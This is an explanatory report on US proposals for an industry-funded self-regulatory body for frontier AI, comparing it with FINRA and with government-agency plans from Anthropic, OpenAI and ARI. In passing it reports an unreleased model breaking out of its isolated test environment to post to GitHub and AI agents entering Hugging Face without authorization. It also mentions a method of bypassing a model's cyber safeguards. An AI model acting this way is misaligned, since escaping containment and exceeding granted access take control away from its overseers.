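# Proposals for a US Self-Regulatory Body for Frontier AI

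## Self-regulatory bodies and how frontier AI is overseen in the United States

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, which are firms in the industry it regulates. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. During 2026 several people and companies proposed a similar body for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which are trained by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), he proposed the idea in April, Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued for it in an essay in July. Days later,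 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped to develop the plan.

The proposals address a few severe harms: a model might help an attacker break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon, deceive its testers, or act outside its operators' control. Loss of control stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when a large number of AI agents got into the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorization, as the law firm Baker Botts recounts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

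### Agency, supervised SRO, private standards body

The rival proposals for regulating frontier AI differ on who should write the rules, pay the staff, punish violations and correct the regulator when it goes wrong.

| | Government agency | Supervised SRO | Purely private standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Agency staff, under powers that Congress grants | The SRO, normally with the approval of a government agency | The firms, or experts whom they appoint |
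| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers, through the money that Congress appropriates each year | The industry, through compulsory fees | The firms, through voluntary dues |
| Who can punish | The agency, sometimes by way of the courts | The SRO, and the government agency alongside it | The body itself, which can expel a firm but has no hold on one that leaves |
| Who can overrule | The courts, Congress and, in practice, the president | The government agency, then the federal courts | Nobody in government, short of general law such as antitrust |

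Car safety is a clear example of regulation by a government agency. Staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-test cars with dummies, publish the results and set national standards. The Associated Press contrasted this with AI in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In a supervised SRO, a government agency (the supervisor) must approve the private body's rules and decisions or can overturn them. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas lists the key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervisor that can direct or veto what the SRO does. Mandatory membership matters most, because a firm that dislikes a rule cannot leave the SRO and stay in business. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, the reliability of the electric grid and horse racing.

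FINRA is only loosely "self-regulatory". Its board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and its rules bind members with the force of law. *Reforming FINRA*, a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls it neither a true self-regulatory organization nor a government agency.

A private standards body has no legal force behind it, so it depends on firms choosing to join and stay, or on customers, insurers or governments making its certificate a condition of doing business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI standards body without government oversight, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

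### One rule, from draft to appeal

In 1938, Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed supervised self-regulatory bodies to police brokers' trading outside the stock exchanges. The National Association of Securities Dealers was founded in 1939, and in 2007 it combined with the member-regulation arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA, according to FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series*.

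A rule change in 2026 shows how the parts of the system work together. For almost 25 years, FINRA had restricted "pattern day traders" in margin accounts, which let customers trade with money borrowed from their broker. Customers fell into this category if they bought and sold the same security on the same day in such an account four or more times within five business days. With some exceptions, they had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. Customers and member firms complained that the restriction no longer suited the market, and in October 2024 FINRA asked for public comment on it.

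FINRA then drafted the amendments. Under its procedure, staff experts research and write a proposal, economists assess its likely costs and benefits, and advisory committees, including separate ones for small and large firms, give their views. The board then decides whether to send the proposal out for another round of comment or straight to the SEC. The board approved these amendments at its meeting of September 17–18, 2025.

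According to the SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), FINRA filed the proposal on December 29, 2025. The SEC published it on January 14 and took comments for three weeks. FINRA answered the comments in March and on April 2 amended the language on when the change would take effect. The SEC approved the amended rule on April 14.

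At this stage, the SEC must decide whether the proposal is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject a proposal, and in this case it took 90. As Thomas notes, the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises on its own initiative.

FINRA (2026) then told its members what the new rule required from June 4, with a phase-in until October 2027 for firms that needed longer. Instead of counting day trades, firms must now check whether a customer's margin account fell short of the equity needed to cover its positions during the day. They can do this either by blocking trades in real time or by making a single calculation. If a customer habitually leaves shortfalls unpaid, and one is still outstanding after five business days, the firm must stop that customer from adding to the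 debt for 90 days or until the shortfall is paid.

FINRA's examiners check brokerage firms' books and practices. If they find a violation that calls for formal discipline, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint with an internal office of hearing officers. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* describes the process from there. A three-person panel hears the case. A FINRA employee chairs it, and the other two members are mainly current and former industry figures on FINRA's committees. The panel explains its decision in writing and uses published guidelines to help choose a penalty. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which puts the penalty on hold during that appeal. It can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

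Supporters of an SRO for AI count speed among its advantages, but the FINRA example is mixed evidence for this. About 18 months passed between the first request for comment and the SEC's approval, including roughly 14 before FINRA filed anything with the SEC. However, the change relaxed an old restriction and was not urgent. In limited circumstances, FINRA can file a rule that takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

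### What exists for frontier AI

No American body has comparable powers over AI models. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration created the office as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most writing on the subject calls it CAISI.

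CAISI's main work on frontier models is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists five developers with such agreements: Anthropic and OpenAI, and more recently Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

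Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. No statute defines its tasks. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but a committee vote is an early stage in the legislative process.

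CAISI has no statute, so an administration can easily rearrange it. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that under this arrangement findings will be softened to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and more money than its current $10 million a year.

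States have gone further than Congress, though not very far. According to CSIS, California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's recently approved S.B. 315 all require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risks, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish a safety framework that sets out these measures, with redactions if needed. RAISE also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois requires an outside evaluation, which California and New York considered but dropped. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Trump administration opposes even the lighter laws, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

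### The federal interventions of mid-2026

The federal government's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered requiring a review of models before release but decided against it. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary program and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

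Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive covering two models, Mythos 5 and its public-facing version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export. The directive therefore barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no way to check each user's nationality.

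The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from certain cybersecurity tasks, and regarded the problem as narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the directive as the first known use of this kind of export-control authority. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

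On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The same day, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted domestic organizations. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

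Developers objected to how this was done more than to the idea that government could stop a model. Anthropic held that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Instead, it got a letter without details and two and a half weeks of private negotiation. By contrast, a small brokerage facing discipline from FINRA gets a hearing, written reasons and a route to court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" and could give no date for general release.

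No official disowned the controls in public, so the evidence that officials were unhappy too has to be inferred from what they did. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reports that the plan for a FINRA-like regulator, which Wiles was reviewing by July, followed complaints about the controls. Thomas concludes that neither side thought the improvised approach was working. He advocates the SRO model and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

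Critics outside both camps worried more about the power the episode had revealed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that a president who can hold back a model in secret, under no published standard, can also favor a friendly company or punish a hostile one. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier models and declined to publish it.

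The administration has since leaned toward voluntary measures. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to act on the findings, but it has no formal means of enforcement. A new White House task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. In an interview published on October 3, Bessent said that people at the labs have to accept responsibility and urged the industry to police itself, The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported. That position is hard to reconcile with the plan he had reportedly helped to write, which called for a compulsory regulator answering to the SEC.

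The federal government has shown that it can stop a frontier model, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when it should. Its expert office can test models but cannot act on the results. Who should have the authority to block the release of a dangerous model, and who should pay for finding out whether a model is dangerous?

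## The case for an industry-funded body under federal supervision

Supporters of a supervised SRO would let this private body decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Mark Thomas argues for this in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), and his first argument is about competition.

A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who fund the computing power for its next model. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing. If the same rules bind every developer, none falls behind by obeying them. Developers cannot easily agree on such rules themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

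The argument so far supports compulsory rules, which a government agency could also impose. The rest of the case is about why a private body should write and enforce them.

### Why a private body

Much of what a regulator needs to know, such as details of training data, training methods and safety tests, is either a trade secret or know-how that only company insiders have. Thomas proposes that the companies lend research and safety staff to the committees that draft the rules. Industry fees would fund the body, so it could also pay market salaries, which federal pay rules prevent agencies from offering.

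AI also changes faster than federal rules. A framework designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and the pace has since increased. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, makes a similar argument for conservatives in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He points out that CAISI says assessing frontier models takes "large-scale, quick-turnaround, high-signal evaluations" and constantly changing methods. An SRO could update its benchmarks as the technology changed and pay for the work from members' fees, without waiting for Congress to appropriate money each year.

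Speed matters more when the harm cannot be undone, because courts assign blame only after it has happened. Thomas adds that developers will discount the threat of lawsuits, since they could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. He concludes that a regulator must act before release, which requires current technical knowledge of each new model.

An SRO's members also have a reason to want the rules enforced against one another. In his July article, Thomas argues that any rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain from its enforcement. This is plausible for a single rule, but a dozen companies may also share an interest in lenient enforcement overall. Thomas would also put the SRO under a legal duty to enforce its rules and let the supervisor punish it for neglecting them.

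Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give a government agency the same advantages. It could let the agency hire outside the federal pay scale, fund it through industry assessments, exempt it from the usual rulemaking procedure and seat industry experts on its committees. But he maintains that Congress has repeatedly combined these features in SROs and never in an agency that regulates directly. His case for an SRO is therefore partly a prediction about what Congress is willing to pass.

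Thomas thinks an SRO could also satisfy both sides of the political dispute over AI legislation. Companies want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but they cannot get one without the support of people worried about safety, who want enforceable rules that the industry is blocking. Hoefer adds that regulation keeps changing even when the federal government does nothing. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and had already rewritten it by 2026.

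### Four versions of the proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls its version a FARO, short for "frontier AI regulatory organization". Google presents it as a familiar kind of institution, with precedents that include state bar associations, FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the electric grid. It also lists the American Medical Association, an odd fit because membership is voluntary and state boards license doctors.

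On July 14, Demis Hassabis published his own plan for a "Standards Body", *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It puts more weight than Google does on testing the models themselves. The fourth version is the plan that Bessent reportedly helped to develop.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Plan that Bessent helped develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations | The same threshold at first, then a test of capabilities | Those whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks | Not reported |
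| Supervisor | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built around CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among other options | A federal overseer, not named | SEC |
| Tests | Safety evaluations, and audits from training to use | Yearly audits of procedure, and later of substance | Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception | Unclear |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory by statute, with a voluntary agreement as a first step | Every frontier developer becomes a member; legal basis not specified | Voluntary at first, then mandatory | Unclear |
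| Sanctions | Extra tests or monitoring by the SRO; suspension or large fines by the supervisor | Not specified | No US deployment without a pass, in the second phase | Not reported |

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and Thomas says that only a handful of models on the market were trained with more than 10^26 of them. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so both he and Google treat the threshold as temporary. Google wants to replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

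A more important difference is who can move the threshold. Hassabis would let the Standards Body decide, and Google would let either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology do so. Thomas gives the decision to the supervisor, because the threshold determines who pays the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules, and established companies would want to set it to their advantage. He would also let individual companies be designated as members if they had clearly structured themselves to stay below it. Hoefer agrees that members should not control the threshold. This position is safer, since otherwise a few companies would be deciding their competitors' obligations.

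Google's FARO would at first check a company's procedures, not its models. Each developer would publish a safety framework that sets out levels of risk, the measures it takes at each level, how it protects unreleased models against theft or tampering, and its plans for serious incidents. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

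Under Google's plan, auditors would work from an agreed set of documents. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished the report and sent it to the FARO. Google wants the reports kept confidential because they may reveal security weaknesses and trade secrets. However, until the FARO has substantive standards of its own, a developer could pass by writing a weak framework and following it. An annual audit may also come months after a new model's release, and until then the main check would be the developer's own assurances.

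The proposals also differ on models used only inside the company that develops them. Thomas would require these to pass safety evaluations too, while Google and Hassabis tie their checks mainly to release. Two recent incidents support Thomas's approach, because a test shortly before release would have come too late in both. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to work in an isolated environment during internal testing. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment to post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also in a safety test, as 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by The Information.

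Less detail is public about the Bessent plan than about the other proposals. According to Claims Journal, it would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards, because financial firms worry about cyberattacks that use AI. When Bloomberg reported on the plan, Trump had not reviewed it, and it was unclear which tests it would require, who would fund the regulator or exactly what the SEC would do. The comparison with FINRA suggests compulsory membership, but Bloomberg described the plan as closer to the voluntary review system in Trump's earlier executive order.

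### Voluntary review, then a required pass

In the first phase of Hassabis's plan, developers of frontier models would voluntarily share each new model with the Standards Body "up to 30 days before release". Kahn reports this as at least 30 days, a much stronger commitment, because under Hassabis's wording a developer could share a model a week before release and still comply.

The body would then test the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It would also check whether the model tries to get around its safeguards or shows signs of deception, and whether people can read the intermediate text the model produces while reasoning. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests related to national security. If a critical vulnerability was found after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

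Developers would help design these tests at first, but a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it safer. Hassabis therefore wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers. He suggests revising the tests every quarter to begin with, and dropping any benchmark that has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models.

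The second phase begins once the testing has proved "effective and robust". "Formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or when.

The plan's main weakness is that testing would start out voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety research organization LawZero, accepts the practical argument for starting this way, but he told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, Kahn writes. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, is less patient. He points out that international standards for banking and against money laundering worked because breaking them carried real penalties, according to TechCentral.

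Hoefer sees FINRA's history as support for a voluntary start, since Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. But that history is also a warning about waiting too long to make membership mandatory, because the requirement came 45 years after the Maloney Act, and Hassabis believes that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain is probably only a few years away.

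Until the second phase, the plan relies partly on prestige to attract companies. Hassabis told Axios that he thinks being recognized as a frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). This may appeal to a company that expects to do well, but one that expects to fail or is racing a competitor has less reason to take part.

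Hassabis also suggests that the body could tighten its approach in a serious enough situation, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This would be a much greater power than requiring models to pass tests before they reach the US market, because a slowdown would have to limit what companies train and use internally. Hassabis leaves open what would trigger one, who would order it and whether a company could refuse. Still, each developer may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too, and a body to which they all belong could arrange that.

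The plan quickly won industry support. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. These endorsements show that the idea is politically possible, but they are weak evidence that the companies would accept the second phase, because nobody has to give anything up in the first.

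### Making the SRO write rules

In April, Thomas proposed two speeds for rulemaking, based on FINRA's. A full proposal would go through public comment and agency review, with a legal deadline of months rather than years for approval. Smaller changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once, and the agency would have a limited time to suspend them.

By July he had identified a further problem. An SRO has little reason to keep writing rules for its own members. Left alone, its best strategy would be to write one set that satisfies the law and then stop. Thomas's answer has four steps:

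1. The supervisor asks the SRO for a rule on a particular subject and sets a deadline under the statute.
2. The SRO's technical staff draft a rule, and its board decides whether to approve it.
3. The supervisor reviews the draft and can approve it, edit it or send it back.
4. If the SRO misses the deadline or its answer is inadequate, the supervisor writes its own rule.

The threat in the last step is meant to make the earlier steps work, because the industry would rather draft a rule itself than have the government do it. Existing supervisors have only part of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electric grid's SRO to propose a standard on a specific matter, but Thomas says the commission cannot impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules but rarely does.

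Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects within the SRO's legal remit, so that a politically motivated supervisor could not take over the drafting. The supervisor would have to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and the SRO could challenge the supervisor in court.

The deadline for the SRO is an improvement on the April version. Most of the delay in FINRA's day-trading change came before the SEC received anything, so a deadline for the agency alone would have saved little time. But the supervisor's threat to write a rule itself is only credible if it has people who could write a good technical rule without the industry's help, and CAISI's budget is small. The government would therefore still have to pay to build its own expertise, and without it the industry would remain in control of the rules.

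### From examination to appeal

Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, and Google and Hassabis do leave most of it out. Thomas would have the SRO work mainly through examinations, as FINRA does. Its examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release.

If the examiners found a possible violation and the developer disputed it, the two sides would first try to reach a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. The rare disputes they could not settle would go to formal adjudication. The developer could appeal the result to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

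In an example from Thomas's April article, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The rules then require its developer to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must reduce the danger or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency can sue to suspend the model.

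By July, Thomas expected a different division of labor. The SRO would handle examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would handle major violations that warranted a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use. It would also keep the power to act directly against any member, so the SRO could not protect a company by ignoring a violation.

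How well this would work in an emergency depends on whether the model stays in use during the dispute. An unreleased model that has not passed stays off the market, but a dangerous model already in use could keep running for months if an appeal put the penalty on hold, as an internal appeal does at FINRA. Hoefer wants the supervisor to review serious sanctions before they take effect, which protects companies from a private body's mistakes but adds to the delay. A workable law would probably need a power to suspend a model at once, with a review by the supervisor within days, but Thomas does not propose one.

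### Which agency should supervise

The supervisor in Thomas's design would have a large job. Besides approving rules and hearing appeals, it would approve the SRO's budget, examine the SRO itself and set the membership threshold. He finds drawbacks in every candidate:

- **The SEC** has more experience of overseeing SROs than any other agency. It lacks the technical expertise to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the arrangements for handling classified information that such work requires.
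- **The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission** have political baggage and settled cultures that do not suit AI.
- **A new independent agency** would have no such history, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.
- **A committee of several agencies** would be cumbersome, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council has been in finance.
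- **The Energy Department** has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy.
- **The Treasury** is too far removed from the technology.
- **The Commerce Department** tends to favor industry.

He settles on Commerce because CAISI is already there. In April he wanted a new agency that would leave CAISI's existing work alone, but in July he proposed splitting CAISI. Its model testing and its coordination with other agencies would become the core of the new supervisor, and the rest of its work, such as developing standards, would stay with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, also suggests Commerce.

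Kahn's legal argument for the SEC is that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's role in grid reliability contradicts this. In any case, the SEC's existing authority covers securities, so a body that decides whether AI models are safe would need a new legal basis whichever agency supervised it.

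Thomas's objection to the SEC is persuasive, since an agency can learn to supervise a private regulator more easily than it can learn to test models for dangerous capabilities. He may be too quick to reject the Energy Department, which Google includes among its options. The department oversees the National Labs, and Hassabis would rely on them for some of the most sensitive tests. Commerce has a drawback too, because developers may doubt that it would keep to an agreed procedure after it issued the June directive to Anthropic.

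### What government backing would make binding

The government could support an industry body in several ways, and they differ greatly in whom they bind.

**A statute** is the strongest option. Congress could require every developer above the threshold to join the SRO, pay fees and obey its rules, and could exempt developers' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Thomas considers legislation essential for the full system. Hassabis's second phase would also need it, because no federal law generally requires a model to pass a safety test before release. Hoefer would have any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Even a statute might not prevent another surprise like the one in June, because, as TechCentral notes of Hassabis's plan, a standards body would not take away the government's export-control powers. Congress would have to limit those separately.

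**Procurement conditions** reach only companies that want to sell to the federal government. Under Thomas's plan, CAISI would approve the SRO's standards, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that met them. A developer that refused would lose government business but could still sell to everyone else, so the pressure to comply would depend on how much federal contracts were worth to it.

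A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, would protect the companies that signed it from antitrust liability. They could then form a preliminary version of the SRO and write testing guidelines together. Thomas argues that companies would join early to shape rules that were likely to last. No company would have to sign, so the agreement could not stop the least careful developer from releasing a model.

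Federal endorsement alone does not bind companies. The voluntary program under the June 2 executive order is close to endorsement, since, as The Next Web notes, a company that sees government review as a commercial disadvantage can opt out. Endorsement can still have some effect over time. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expects that participation may become normal in the industry and that the government's tests may influence later regulation or procurement.

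Thomas would combine these, starting with a Defense Production Act agreement and procurement conditions while Congress works on a statute. The president has the power to take each of the early steps, but the administration has not taken them. Over the summer it circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such an order could direct federal agencies, but it could not force a company to join unless an existing law supported the requirement.

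Even so, the draft met resistance. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in August. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, cites a Politico report that by early September the White House was considering two options: a body like FINRA, or voluntary ratings like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had wanted federal oversight and are now planning a body without it.

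## The case for a government regulator

In June 2026, months before they began planning a private standards body, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal legislation that would have a government agency oversee frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, published a stricter plan in August. All three plans use private assessors, but none lets an industry body make binding rules or punish its members.

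### Why public authority

Testers can estimate the danger of releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but how much danger to accept is not a purely technical question, and most of the people at risk have no dealings with the developer. OpenAI argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that representative government should make such choices, including how fast AI development proceeds. Congress and voters have much more control over a government agency than over the board of a private body. Congress can summon the agency's head, cut its budget or rewrite its powers, and voters can replace the administration that runs it.

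A supervised SRO partly answers this objection, because a government agency can reject its rules. But the agency usually starts from an industry draft, and it needs time and expertise to show what is wrong with it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers be allowed to contribute to safety standards, since they have the deepest technical knowledge, but that the government always write them.

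The main argument for a government regulator is that developers profit from weak rules, which let them release models sooner and more cheaply, while agency staff gain nothing directly from them. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would revise its minimum standards on a fixed cycle and could never reduce the margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could require it of everyone. In an SRO, the industry's representatives would have to accept the extra cost themselves. Agencies are open to industry influence too, for example when an official hopes for a job at a company he regulates, so ARI would restrict job moves between examiners and developers.

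The government also has classified knowledge that a private body lacks. Testers need some of it to judge whether a model gives real help with building a nuclear or biological weapon. OpenAI adds that the government has secure computing facilities and can coordinate with other countries. This is a strong argument for government testing but a weaker one for government rulemaking, since a private body could rely on federal experts for the sensitive tests, as Hassabis proposes.

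The need for legal compulsion is another argument for a government regulator. A private body can fine an unwilling developer or block its model only if Congress gives it that power, so a compulsory SRO needs a statute just as a new regulator does. An SRO could start sooner only as a voluntary body, which the least careful developer could decline to join.

### Three blueprints

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint |
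|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Those with the most capable models; no figure given | Those training models with at least 10^26 operations that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
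| Who sets safety standards | Mainly each developer, in a framework it must publish and follow | Congress, building on state laws, with technical standards from CAISI | A federal regulator |
| Who checks | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI before release; private auditors and assessors periodically | Government examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers |
| Who can stop a model | Several options, including a court at an agency's request | Only the developer | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
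| State laws on the same risks | Overridden only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden | Stricter laws stay in force |

Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of the one Thomas and Google propose, but its financial test would exempt smaller companies. ARI's proposed rules would cover models that a developer uses only internally, because a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

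### Anthropic's agency and its draft bill

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices and test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the worst risks. Mythos's cyber capabilities convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough.

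Amodei now wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models, like aircraft, would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that failed. This power would apply only to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He leaves open whether the agency would run the tests itself or authorize and inspect private organizations to do so.

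Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" (2026) proposes a law that would require developers to test their own models, publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions.

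One of Anthropic's options would let an agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for these penalties and might be barred from acting on its own risk assessment. The second limit would remove much of the advantage the government gets from classified information. If intelligence officials knew of a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency would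 have to argue that the evaluation was inadequate.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the harm could exceed $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The harm would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that its developer could no longer control.

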